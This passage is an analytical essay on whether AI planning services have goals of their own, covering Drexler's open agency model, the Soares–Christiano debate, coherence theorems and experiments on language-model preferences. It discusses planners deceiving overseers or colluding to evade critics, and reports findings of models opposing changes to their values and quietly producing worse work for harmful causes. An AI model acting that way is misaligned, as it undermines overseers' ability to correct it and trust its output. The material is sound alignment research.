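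Drexler also argues that leaders can deliberate slowly about strategy and still respond quickly to events. United States officials, for example, have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, but it provides for an immediate counterstrike. Leaders could likewise approve an AI-written strategy that allows great flexibility in an emergency. If they had to choose quickly, they could read through a menu of good options and follow their instincts. He expects senior people to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out, because as decisions become more important, giving up authority brings less extra benefit and more risk.

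The argument works best for rare, slow decisions. Leaders who authorise automatic responses in advance have made a choice, but the result depends on how well they foresaw the circumstances. A leader with a minute to choose from a list of plans relies heavily on the system that wrote it. Drexler replies that developers can optimise advice for the results it would have if people accepted it, which would remove the planner's reason to push them towards one option.

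Many decisions also fall between tactics and strategy. At the hospital, assigning tonight's nurses looks tactical and setting next year's staffing policy looks strategic, but closing a ward for the weekend could be either. Drexler gives reasons to expect people to keep the largest decisions, but no rule for those in between, which are probably far more common.

### Curing cancer without a single goal

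Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), had described a superintelligent system told to cure cancer. Nothing in that goal would stop the system from stealing resources, covering the planet with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people for experiments. This suggests that someone must define human welfare precisely before giving an AI so broad a task.

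Drexler answers that nobody needs to give the whole task of curing cancer to one system. Biomedical research is already divided into many jobs, and even one new treatment draws on many skills. Some people develop laboratory techniques, run experiments or model biological systems, while others manage projects and decide which proposals to fund. Doctors treat patients, and regulators, legislatures and citizens' groups oversee the work. AI could take over a full range of the technical and managerial jobs one at a time, and none of them would include an instruction to cure cancer by any means.

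Drexler treats oversight as part of the task. Law and institutional rules already require people to review clinical trials, for example, so a system that skipped the review would not have done the job. He would use AI to help people review better. One system could describe a research proposal by its likely consequences for people, and another could predict which parts people would object to and point those out. He also denies that such systems need a formal definition of welfare. Translation programs do what their users want although nobody has formally defined a good translation, and he thinks the same may be true of many other tasks.

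Drexler's argument is strong for a laboratory robot, which would have neither the instructions nor the means to kidnap anyone if it ran one experiment on a fixed budget. The argument is weaker for systems that manage projects and allocate money, because somebody has to decide how the pieces fit together. People keep the broad goal of curing cancer if they make that decision themselves, but they hand it to a single planner if they ask a planning service for the research programme that would save the most lives, even if each job within the programme is narrow. They could still reject the plan, and much of Drexler's argument depends on their doing so competently.

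### The open agency model

In 2019 Drexler found it difficult to imagine developers treating all of cancer research as one task for a generic system to learn. Large language models soon weakened that part of his argument, since a single model can discuss trial design, write code and draft a budget. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler still divides the labour, but into roles that don't require separate systems. He says that large models of any capability could fill some or all of these roles.

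An open agency works as follows:

- Generative models receive a goal as a prompt and propose many different plans, most of which end up discarded.
- Other models criticise and compare the plans, and people choose among them.
- Task-focused agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules and budgets.
- Independent monitors check the results, and the planners revise the plan.

Drexler contrasts an open agency with a unitary agent, which keeps its goals, plans and actions inside one system. A unitary agent might defend its goals against change or hide its plans. In an open agency, the goal comes with the request, and the plan has to be readable because other systems must carry it out. Drexler accepts unitary agents for narrow tasks that require fast decisions, such as driving or playing board games. He intends his model for projects like building a factory or developing a drug.

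The arrangement resembles LLM-Modulo but adds competing planners, a human choice among the survivors and continued review while the work is under way.

*Role Architectures* explains why Drexler thought language models suited these roles. A base model, which has only been trained to predict text, has no reason to prefer predicting one text over another. It does not learn from the success or failure of its own actions. It also normally starts each conversation with the same parameters and no memory of the last. If a task needs lasting memory, as with the library in the design service, he recommends storing information that people can read and audit.

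Drexler also warns that language models can play any character in their training data, including deceptive ones that seek power, and that the data include many stories about AI systems that turn on humanity. In a footnote he adds that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, could create strong preferences in the model itself. This concession is significant because developers routinely train models this way before releasing them. His description of a model with no preferences therefore fits base models much better than the products people ask for plans.

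Drexler assumes that models usually do roughly what people want but sometimes make serious mistakes, so he wants the arrangement to tolerate faults. No single proposal, evaluation or action should matter too much, and people should be able to stop or change a plan between steps.

### Why evolution may be a poor guide

Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, offered a more general reason to doubt that capable systems will have goals of their own. He revised the essay in January 2026 and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. (In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he admits that the original title left out important qualifications.)

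Drexler compares two kinds of selection. Evolution acted on whole animals, and those that failed to keep themselves alive left no descendants, so every mental ability we know from animals developed to serve survival and reproduction. AI developers select parameters, training methods and designs by how well they perform tasks. They can delete a system and copy its useful parts into the next one, so what gets passed on does not depend on the system's own survival. Drexler concludes that self-preservation, which is fundamental to animal minds, is optional in artificial ones. He says AI systems show "responsive agency" by default, meaning they apply their intelligence when given a task or role.

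In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler accepts that AI systems can pursue goals. He calls this contingent agency because it comes from particular conditions, such as imitation of human behaviour, training through interaction with an environment, or a design that keeps goals in place over time. He argues that developers can change these conditions, whereas an inborn drive would be harder to counter. He considers training through interaction a source of risk, and had already warned in 2019 that a system trained to maximize the money flowing into certain accounts might, with internet access, manipulate the news or crash a power grid. But he doesn't think such training has to produce a lasting desire, since a system trained to win a game is not trained to want to play it often, or at all.

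He also argues that his opponents carry the heavier burden of proof. People who expect dangerous agency from every sufficiently capable AI must defend a universal claim, while he needs to show only that some designs stay bounded and steerable. That is fair, but his essay also makes a claim about what happens by default, which one example of a safe design cannot establish. Training on human text and training through interaction are both common, and a planner that acquired goals through either would be just as dangerous even if its developers could have trained it differently.

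Drexler expects selection to create a different danger. Developers choose systems that please people, much as breeders choose docile cattle, but a system can please people while damaging their judgement. With a planning service, the danger would be plans that managers find more appealing than they should.

### Planning capacity without ulterior motives

An agent needs goals, an understanding of its situation, and the capacity to plan and to act. A human being has all four, but an organisation can get them from different sources. The hospital's managers supply the goal and much of the information, the service supplies the planning, and the staff carry out the plan. These parts still partly depend on each other. Which facts are worth collecting depends on the goal and on the plans under consideration, so a planner may have to request information as it works.

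Human advisers can have ulterior motives, as when a consultant recommends more consultancy. Good advisers try to set their own interests aside, and people can plan for goals they do not share. A bank's security officer can work out in detail how to rob her own bank, so a planner need not want the outcome it is planning for. But the officer makes her plan because she has a goal of her own, which is to protect the bank. Her example therefore does not show whether a planner with no goals at all could be equally good.

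Planning does not seem to require an ulterior motive. Building a strong general planner without one may still be difficult in practice, because training could produce a motive by accident or a developer could add one on purpose. A hospital using the planner would have trouble detecting either. Some biases matter less. For example, a habit of never suggesting illegal actions would shape all of a planner's plans but would not lead it to seek power.

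### Whether one component holds the whole problem

Dividing a service into components may only move the danger into one of them. If the core of the design service does nearly all the difficult thinking, it will also have whatever makes a powerful planner hard to trust. The conversational interface and the library would be easy to make safe, but they were not the source of concern. Some planning tasks may also be hard to divide further, because a good plan often depends on one system considering the whole problem.

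The open agency model answers the second point fairly well. Drexler separates proposing, choosing and acting, but he allows one highly capable model to write an entire plan. The planner can therefore consider the whole hospital without having the authority to change it.

If no single core system can be trusted, Drexler would use several. Some would propose competing plans and others would look for flaws, so a deceptive planner would need the others to cooperate. He lists conditions that make such collusion easier: few participants, similar histories and objectives, repeated dealings that everyone can observe, and a scheme that still works if some participants refuse. Developers can reverse all of these by using many different systems, giving each only the information its task requires, resetting them between problems and rewarding critics for exposing bad plans. One honest critic might then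 be enough to defeat the deception. Drexler adds that systems clever enough to infer one another's existence would also infer that some of the others were adversaries and that collusion was risky.

The reply depends on diversity among the models, which later versions of the proposal make optional. *Role Architectures* considers using a single model for all the roles, with little more than a different prompt for each. That would be cheap, but copies of one model share a history, and Drexler includes shared history among the conditions for collusion. The copies could also fail together without colluding, by overlooking the same thing. The planning agents that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested gained almost nothing from a critic that used the same model. Several planners from separate developers would provide better protection, though many developers train on much the same text.

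### What the safeguards would consist of

Drexler's proposals are least specific about the most important services. Under these proposals, a company using a superhuman planner for its strategy should compare several plans, consult critics and make the final choice itself. But the proposals don't specify how different the planners must be, how much each critic should know, or what evidence should be enough to reject a plan that every critic has approved. *The Resource Frame* lists detailed organisational designs, including how they would handle particular kinds of failure, as a subject it does not cover.

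Readers of the open agency post raised similar objections. One argued that even if every component were mostly well behaved, the whole could still go wrong, because each part of an organisation has a reason to seek a larger budget. The same reader doubted that a system involving so many people could act fast enough against a hostile AI. Another reader answered that the agency could run in real time if AI models evaluated the plans by predicting what the users would want. But this would remove the human choice that Drexler's version relies on.

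His general defence is that institutions already achieve difficult things with unreliable people. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* gives the example of spacecraft that reached the Moon although no single person fully understood them. Authority, budgets and review kept the work on course, and Drexler thinks AI components could be more transparent and steerable than employees with ambitions of their own. But the engineers who reviewed those spacecraft were roughly as capable as those who designed them. The hospital's managers would be reviewing plans from a system that understood hospitals far better than they did, and they would need other AI systems to find the flaws in a plan.

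## Whether searching for a good plan implies wanting the outcome

The core of Drexler's design service scores plans by their predicted results and returns the plan with the highest score. A short argument concludes that any such service already wants something. It can't rank plans by their results without also ranking the results:

score(plan) = V(predicted outcome of the plan)

If V gives a higher number to an average wait of 120 minutes than to one of 240, the service ranks the shorter wait higher, and this ranking determines which plan the managers receive. A ranking of outcomes that guides choices is roughly what people mean by a preference. On this argument, any planner that searches for good plans has preferences, so nobody could build a powerful planner without them.

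The argument does not show that choosing a plan amounts to choosing an outcome. A person who preferred shorter waits would remind the managers if they forgot about the plan, whereas V, like the parameter in Karnofsky's tool, affects only what the service returns. A critic could answer that this is true only of simple planners, and that a system able to solve long and difficult problems would have to be more persistent.

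### Soares and Christiano on wanting

Soares made that case in an online essay in 2023. He uses "want" only to describe behaviour. In this sense, an AI wants an outcome if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. In an example he adapts from Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but the word would start to be useful if the blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples.

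Soares claims that succeeding at long tasks and wanting things in this sense are nearly the same thing. A ten-year plan for a hospital will run into strikes, epidemics and budget cuts. A system that switched to a new target after each surprise would rarely reach the original one, so a system that does reach it must keep steering back towards it. He also claims, with less argument, that the target need not be the one people trained the system on or asked for. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans ended up wanting good food and the admiration of friends, and they later invented contraception. A system with a target of its own would treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

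Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, replied that a system may be good at answering "which action would maximize X?" without wanting X. He proposed asking the same system how to maximize Y. If it still works towards X, it wants X in the sense that matters for safety. If it gives a good answer about Y, it may only be using a general skill at working out which actions lead to which results.

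Some of Soares's readers made a similar point about chess programs, which plan many moves ahead but do nothing to stop an opponent who overturns the board. Soares had already granted that chess programs want to win in a limited sense, since a strong one reaches checkmate whatever its opponent plays. Both descriptions are accurate, because a chess program overcomes every obstacle in its model of the game and no others. The delivery planner does the same within its model of roads and packages.

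Another reader said that he could devise a plan to destroy the world without wanting to carry it out. A defender of Soares answered that this changes the subject, because Soares accepts that a system can plan for X without wanting X and asks whether it could do so without wanting anything at all. The reader admitted that he would be pursuing the goal of answering the question. The example of the bank's security officer also leaves open whether a system could plan without wanting anything.

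Soares had also argued, in an earlier comment, that a planner often can't write down a complete plan in advance. Suppose the hospital reviews its progress every week for a year, and each review can have three results. A plan with separate instructions for every possible sequence of results would need

3⁵² ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ branches

Many branches would call for the same response, so a real plan could be much shorter. But a surprising result may require someone to rethink the problem, and a planner that wrote everything in advance would have to do that rethinking for countless surprises that never happen. Soares concluded that on such problems a planner can fail to find a plan, run out of time or memory, tell people to run a reasoning system as events unfold, or ask for observations and return small steps one at a time, which people may not understand. The last two could work, but people would have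 to trust whatever does the reasoning during the year.

One commenter asked why people couldn't query the planner again whenever something changed. He imagined training an AI for six-month projects by having a person rate each hour of its work on how much it seemed to help. The AI might then aim only for a good rating each hour, while the project advanced over six months. He compared this to a company, whose employees don't need to care about its long-term goals. Someone objected that employees do want to satisfy their bosses. The commenter agreed, but said that this want can be short-term, and that the danger depends greatly on how far ahead it extends.

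Christiano's main objection was that the argument uses "want" in two ways. If an AI wants X whenever it responds to a request for X with strategies that get around obstacles, then language models already want things, and people can change what they want by changing the request. But arguments about dangerous AI depend on wants that people can't control or test for. A defender of Soares conceded much of this. He proposed first establishing that skill at long tasks goes with wanting, and then arguing separately about whether people could see and control what the AI wanted. He thought people could do both fairly well with the language models of the time, but doubted this would last once developers relied more on reinforcement learning.

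Soares's argument is strong when applied to a whole deployed system. A hospital that queries its planner every night and acts on the answers will keep correcting its course towards the 120-minute target, and it must do so to reach it. But the managers can change the target by editing the request, so this persistence does not show that the planner has preferences of its own. Christiano does not think such preferences are unlikely in general. He expects that a system which earns high reward in many different settings may come to want reward, or something that regularly accompanies it. That would result from training, and he sees no special link to the length of the task.

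### What coherence theorems prove

Some people have tried to reach Soares's conclusion by a mathematical route. A coherence theorem shows that choices meeting certain conditions of consistency can be described as maximizing a utility function. The best known comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in the 1940s considered choices between lotteries, meaning outcomes with probabilities attached. Their conditions are usually given as four:

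- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that for any chooser who meets these conditions there is a utility function U such that

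the chooser prefers L to M exactly when the expected value of U is higher for L than for M

Suppose a manager's utility function U assigns 1 to an average wait of 100 minutes and 0 to an average of 200. If she is indifferent between a guaranteed average of 140 minutes and an even chance of 100 or 200, then U(140) = 0.5. The function therefore reflects her attitude to risk as well as which waits she prefers.

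People who break the conditions can lose money for nothing. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up where he started. This suggests that a very capable AI would avoid such losses and therefore act as if it were maximizing expected utility. But the theorem assumes a chooser who already has preferences over lotteries, so it can't show that a planner must have any. It also doesn't restrict what the preferences are about.

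Drexler shows that von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for rational agency require very little. A system violates them only if it makes choices that no utility function could explain. A system that values all outcomes equally can't do that, and neither can one that acts only once, because a single choice can't conflict with another. He extends this to predictive models of any level of intelligence, arguing that a fixed function that predicts the result of a plan can't violate the conditions by predicting. Such systems count as rational agents in this sense without pursuing anything beyond the immediate task.

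The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that the conclusion is just as easy to satisfy. For any behaviour at all, one can construct a utility function that the behaviour maximizes, provided the function may depend on everything that happens over time:

U(history) = 1 if the system always does in it what it would in fact do, and 0 otherwise

A robot that only twitches can perfectly maximize a utility function, so the fact that an AI maximizes some utility function is no reason to expect it to seize resources.

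The claim becomes informative once there are limits on what U can depend on. For example, U might have to be a simple function of conditions outside the computer, such as how long patients wait. The hospital's service maximizes "the plan returned is the one with the shortest predicted wait", but not "patients wait as little as possible", because a system maximizing the second would also try to get its plan adopted. The theorem applies equally to both, so experiments are needed to find out which one a real planner is closer to.

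The theorems have even less to do with a group of planners and critics. Drexler notes that there is no standard way to combine the utilities of several agents, and that a system composed of rational agents need not maximize any utility function. Suppose three critics rank three hospital plans:

| Critic | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A | B | C |
| Safety | B | C | A |
| Staffing | C | A | B |

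If the critics vote on two plans at a time, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Each critic's preferences are consistent, but no utility function describes the committee's. People therefore can't treat the committee as a single maximizer just because its members are rational, though this doesn't make it safe.

### Selection and control

In 2019 Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, distinguished two kinds of optimization, selection and control, and the distinction explains much of the confusion about whether planners are agents. In selection, a process can generate and evaluate many candidates and keep only the best, as when a program tests a thousand aircraft wings in simulation. In control, a process acts in a world where it gets one course of events and can't go back. A thermostat is an example of control because it can't try several settings on the same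 afternoon and then choose among the results.

A* is a clear case of selection because it evaluates partial plans on a model and discards the bad ones without real-world consequences. The delivery truck's driver is exercising control, because a wrong turn uses up real petrol. Many controllers use selection internally, as when a self-driving car compares several possible paths before turning. Selection may remind people of agency because the two usually occur together in animals and robots.

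A planning service mostly selects, but it also takes one irreversible action when it delivers a plan, and this affects whoever reads it. Whether those effects influence the selection depends on how plans are scored. If the score depends only on what would happen if the managers followed the plan, the service selects among imagined futures, and the effects of delivering the plan are a by-product. If the score also covers what the managers will think of the service or ask it next, the selection serves control.

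It is harder to tell whether language models that write plans directly are searching for a good one. Such a model produces its plan a word at a time and may never compare complete alternatives, but it can also write several drafts in its reasoning and select one. People who read only the finished plan can't tell which happened, or what standard the model used if it chose between drafts.

### Testing the hospital's service

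Researchers could turn Christiano's suggestion of asking about Y into an experiment. They could give the hospital's service 100 unrelated requests, each with two plans that achieve the goal equally well, one of which has the requester consult the service each week. A service with no preference should choose that plan about 50 times. It would choose it 70 times or more by luck in only about one in 25,000 experiments. Researchers would have to vary which plan came first, since language models often choose an option because of its position. They could also measure how strong the preference was by making the plan with consultations slightly worse. If the service still chose that plan when it made patients wait ten minutes longer, its preference would outweigh at least ten minutes of patients' waiting time, even though nobody had requested the consultations.

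*Measuring Goal-Directedness* presents a more general version of this idea. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which expresses how well one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given utility function U. The prediction comes from the most random policy that achieves a given expected utility, so that it assumes nothing about the system except how well it does on U. For a single choice among n plans the definition comes to this:

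p(plan) is proportional to exp(β × U(plan))

score = the average of log₂ p(plan chosen) − log₂(1/n), with β set to the value that predicts best

When β is 0, the prediction gives every plan the same probability. As β grows, it gives more probability to plans with high utility. If there are two plans and the service always chooses the faster one, the score for the goal "short waits" is 1 bit. If it chooses the faster one nine times out of ten, the score is 0.53 bits, and if it chooses at random, the score is 0.

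A high score for the requested goal shows only that the service does its job. To find out whether the service has preferences of its own, researchers would keep the utility function U fixed at something like "more consultations" while the requests changed. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives an algorithm for applying the definition both with a known utility function and when nobody knows which one to try. Neither case requires an explicit causal model. However, a score can reflect only the situations in which someone has observed the service, so it would not reveal a preference that never affected the service's choices in those situations.

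A different worry is that the service might give a worse answer now to influence later requests. Drawing a causal influence diagram helps here. *Agent Incentives* (2021) defines this as a causal graph without loops that has three types of node: decisions, utilities, and structure nodes for everything else. No arrows lead out of utility nodes. For the hospital, arrows would run from the request and the waiting-time records to the plan, and from the plan to the predicted wait, which is the utility.

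*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses such diagrams to find instrumental goals. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. If the service's utility is the predicted wait for this request alone, no path leads from the plan through next month's request to the utility, so leaving a problem unsolved to bring the managers back would not increase the utility. There is such a path if the utility instead adds up scores over many requests.

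According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, if every path from a node to the utility passes through the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence that node is to make it more informative. If the waiting-time records affect the utility only by helping the service choose a plan, the service could have a reason to make them more informative, but not to falsify them. But if its score were also calculated from those records, a second path would run directly from the records to the utility, and falsifying them could raise the score.

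A diagram of this kind can rule out an instrumental goal, if the diagram is correct, but it can't prove that one exists. For a program like A*, someone who reads the code can draw the correct diagram. For a trained planner, researchers would have to compare answers instead. They could send the same request twice, once with a note that the hospital will never use the service again and once with a note that it will return if problems remain. If the plans were consistently worse with the second note, the service would be accepting a worse result this month to get another request next month.

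The remaining test is to change what plans do. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, offer a causal definition of an agent. Roughly, a system is an agent if changing what its actions do would change how it chooses them. If π is the policy a system has when its actions have effects M, then the system is an agent if some other set of effects M′ would have given it a different policy:

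π(M′) ≠ π(M)

The formal version pairs each variable in a causal graph with a second variable that represents the mechanism setting the first. A variable is a decision if its mechanism responds to changes in the mechanism that produces some outcome, even when that outcome has no further effects. This last condition separates outcomes a system aims at from those it uses only as a means.

The result of this test depends on whether someone changes the planner's map or only the real road. If a road closes and a programmer updates the map, the delivery planner finds another route. The planner and programmer together adapt to the
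plan's effects, so together they behave like an agent by this definition. If nobody updates the map, the planner returns the same route, because the real truck has no influence on the computation. The hospital's managers want their service's plan to change when its steps would have different effects. If extra nurses stopped reducing waits, a good planner should stop recommending them. A simple yes to this test is therefore evidence of goal-directed computation, but not of anything more worrying.

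The more revealing version of the test keeps the effects of each step the same and changes whether the plan will be used. Researchers could tell the service in one case that the managers will carry out whatever plan they receive, and in another that the plan is an exercise and nobody will use it. A service that only works out which plan would lead to the shortest wait should give the same answer in both cases. Different answers would suggest that it was trying to achieve something in the real case, although a language model might just be imitating people, who tend to take exercises less seriously.

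### Whether language models rank outcomes consistently

Researchers have not applied exactly these tests to a hospital planner, but several groups have measured related tendencies in language models. The evidence that models have stable rankings of outcomes is much stronger than the evidence that they act on those rankings.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, combined the answers, and fitted a model in which every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

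P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ converts the standardised difference into a probability. If one set of utilities predicts nearly all the choices, the choices are consistent with a single ranking.

Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, where the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce cycles in 25 per cent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

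Mazeika and colleagues also found some worrying preferences. Larger models were more opposed to future changes in their values, though they were also more opposed to gaining power by coercion. The researchers fitted curves to GPT-4o's choices and calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Critics objected most to calculations like that one. They thought a curve fitted to many short answers fell far short of showing that a model is willing to make a trade, and they doubted that the curve would predict the model's direct choices. One of the researchers, replying to a critic, agreed that the models do not have a single utility function and added that the exchange rates moved much closer to equality when a model could reason before answering. The hospital's planner would presumably reason at length before proposing a plan, so the figures from one-letter answers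 may be a poor guide to its plans.

Combining both orders also hides inconsistency, because a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between everything. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a direct check on 30 models, which chose between short-term and long-term options. For horizons of one to five years, several model families changed their answers more than half the time when the order of the options was swapped. A choice that depends on the order is hardly a preference about the future, and many real plans have horizons in this range.

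Preferences measured in one setting may also fail to predict behaviour in another. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reviews several such findings, including work in which models' values looked consistent or inconsistent depending largely on how researchers asked. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to direct questions with their choices in three games where private gain conflicts with the common good. In the control condition, the models' answers suggested more concern for other players and the environment than their choices did. But their choices in one game helped predict their choices in another, so the behaviour was not simply random.

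*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether models act on their rankings. Zhou and Ackerman first measured how seven models ranked outcomes in four areas, such as policies to adopt or countries whose citizens would be saved. The fitted rankings correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of choices that had not been used to fit them. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition, in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing what was at stake.

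| Difference between the two prompts | Share of decided comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranks high, or one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| The prompt urges the model to do its best, or does not | 76.8% |
| The prompt calls the model "world-class", or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning funds something harmful, or nothing in particular | 40.5% |

The models could write better when the prompt urged them to, but they did not do so to bring about an outcome they ranked highly. The confidence interval for the first result ran from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so any effect was probably small. This is good evidence against the simple view that every ranking acts as a motive.

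The harmful outcomes are an important exception. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, excluded outright refusals, and still found worse writing. The models might have been holding back effort, or the mention of harm might have disrupted their writing in some other way. In either case, the work's expected consequences affected its quality, and the models' responses did not mention this. In principle, a hospital could receive a worse plan for closing a clinic than for opening one, with no sign of the difference.

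Effort is also only one way a preference can influence a plan, and perhaps not the most important. A planner could work equally hard on every request and still recommend what it favours. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier research in which models' preferences predicted their advice about charitable donations but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Advice is much closer to what a planning service produces than essay quality is.

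In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between two tasks and then started work on the one they had chosen, so the choice had a consequence for the model. The models' preference for shorter tasks was stronger when the tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when they were creative. They strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. These preferences were stronger and more consistent in more capable models, and several had no obvious source in what developers rewarded. Concurrent work by other researchers, which the paper cites, found only moderate consistency in models' choices.

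Most of these preferences concern the work itself, not what happens after someone uses it. A model can dislike sorting words without wanting any particular outcome in a hospital. A preference for avoiding unwelcome truths could matter more if it also led a model to soften its answers when it had no choice but to respond. A planner might then fail to tell the managers that no plan can reach 120 minutes within their budget. The experiment did not test whether models soften their answers in this way, because they could always choose the other question.

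The preferences were also similar across models. When Wang and colleagues compared how pairs of models ranked ten categories of question, the median correlation was about 0.79, and for professional tasks it was around 0.5 to 0.6. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of larger models resembled one another more closely, and suspected that overlapping training data was the cause. This weakens the protection Drexler hoped to get from competing planners. If a hospital bought plans from three developers whose models all had the same bias, its managers could miss that bias even after comparing the plans carefully.

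## Whether effective plans are dangerous no matter who carries them out

A plan can do harm even if the planner that produced it has no preferences. Suppose the hospital's service proposes a text message telling local people that the emergency department is only for life-threatening conditions. Fewer people come and the average wait falls below 120 minutes, but some patients with early signs of a stroke stay at home. The harm to them is the same whether the plan came from a scheming AI, a simple search program or a human consultant. Some researchers think most plans for achieving difficult goals are harmful in this way. If they are right, it matters much less whether a planner has preferences or acts on its own plans.

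### The work and the system that does it

In a text chat debate with Yudkowsky in September 2021, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo imagined a system that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked why this would be safer. If a superintelligent system designed microscopic machines, he saw no obvious difference between the system sending the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory and a person retyping them into an email. He also asked what criterion the system had used to select its plans.

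Yudkowsky also described a malfunctioning time machine that outputs whatever will lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no mind and can't want paperclips, but its output may be a set of steps that kills its programmers if their deaths would lead to more paperclips. He argued that this danger comes from facts about which actions lead to which results, and that those facts are the same for every planner. He therefore advised Ngo to begin with the task: "What work are you trying to do, never mind how it gets done?"

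If people will oppose a project, every successful plan for it must include some way of dealing with their opposition, whoever writes the plan. Yudkowsky agreed that a plan can be safe if it does very little. His example was a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" Nobody could save the world by following that advice. A plan that made it possible would be hard to find, and the planner would need to predict and exploit many complicated facts about the world. If the search were aimed at slightly the wrong result, the planner would apply all that skill to achieving that result.

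Ngo thought this missed the distinction between reasoning about consequences and trying to bring them about. A planner could do only the former if it worked out what someone should do in a hypothetical situation. Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner could be described and would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous, but he doubted that ordinary training would produce one. He also pointed out that if someone entered the real world as the hypothetical situation, the same planner would return a powerful plan for the real world.

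Ngo asked whether training could produce a planner that spent 99 per cent of its thinking on the task and only 1 per cent on outwitting the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that 1 per cent would be lethal if a system that designed such machines spent it thinking about how to kill its operators. He would accept only a share too small for the system to finish that thought.

Yudkowsky is right that the effects of following a plan depend on its steps and not on its author's motives, but that alone doesn't make effective plans harmful. The recipe for a good vaccine, for example, has large, good effects whoever manufactures it. The argument also needs a claim about how many effective plans would hurt people.

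### Why a search for what works might find harmful plans

That claim comes from *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raymond Arnold's paraphrase of a conversation with alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. The great majority would fail. Most of those that might work involve acquiring resources, because money, laboratories and influence help with almost any hard task. Drexler expects a bounded planner not to pursue these instrumental subgoals for itself, but here they are steps in the plan.

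Wentworth adds that most ways of acquiring resources conflict with human values. Specifying "get more laboratories" takes far less information than specifying everything that people would object to along the way. A search that selects only for success does not select for plans that meet all those unstated conditions. Wentworth stresses that he is only listing plans, and that the argument does not require an agent to choose one or act on it.

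Arnold suggests that an optimistic researcher would inspect the plans and reject the bad ones. He objects that people may not be able to tell which plans are bad, and that they may have to read a great many before they reach a good one.

Some invented numbers show how the two difficulties combine. Suppose there are a million candidate plans, of which 100 would succeed, and only 5 of those are acceptable. A search that returns any successful plan with equal probability will return an acceptable one 5 per cent of the time. Now add a reviewer who passes every acceptable plan and catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones:

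| Successful plans | Before review | Approved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 5 | 5 |
| Harmful | 95 | 0.95 |
| Total | 100 | 5.95 |

About 16 per cent of the approved plans are harmful (0.95 ÷ 5.95). The reviewer would also have to read about 17 plans, on average, to approve one.

The million does not affect this result, as long as the search can discard the plans that fail. The ratio of harmful to acceptable plans among the successful ones matters far more. If half the successful plans were acceptable, only about 1 per cent of approved plans would be harmful. If one in a thousand were acceptable, about 91 per cent of approved plans would be harmful.

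The calculation also assumes that the search doesn't favour harmful plans. It might, because a plan that ignores patients' interests has more ways to reach its target and may score higher. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches 99 per cent of these plans. A reviewer with that record on ordinary plans could do much worse on plans selected by a powerful search, since selection tends to pick out a grader's mistakes. A second, equally good reviewer whose errors were independent would reduce the harmful share to about 0.2 per cent, but one that missed the same plans wouldn't reduce it at all.

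Nobody knows the real ratio. It isn't clear how to count plans, since a plan that could be printed on ten colours of paper might count as one plan or ten. The risk to a requester depends on how often their particular planner proposes harmful plans. A language model trained on human writing will mostly propose the kinds of plans that people write down, and few proposals for treating cancer involve kidnapping. A planner that searches far beyond what people have tried would lose much of this protection. Wentworth's claim is therefore more convincing for planners that search widely than for those that stay close to human practice.

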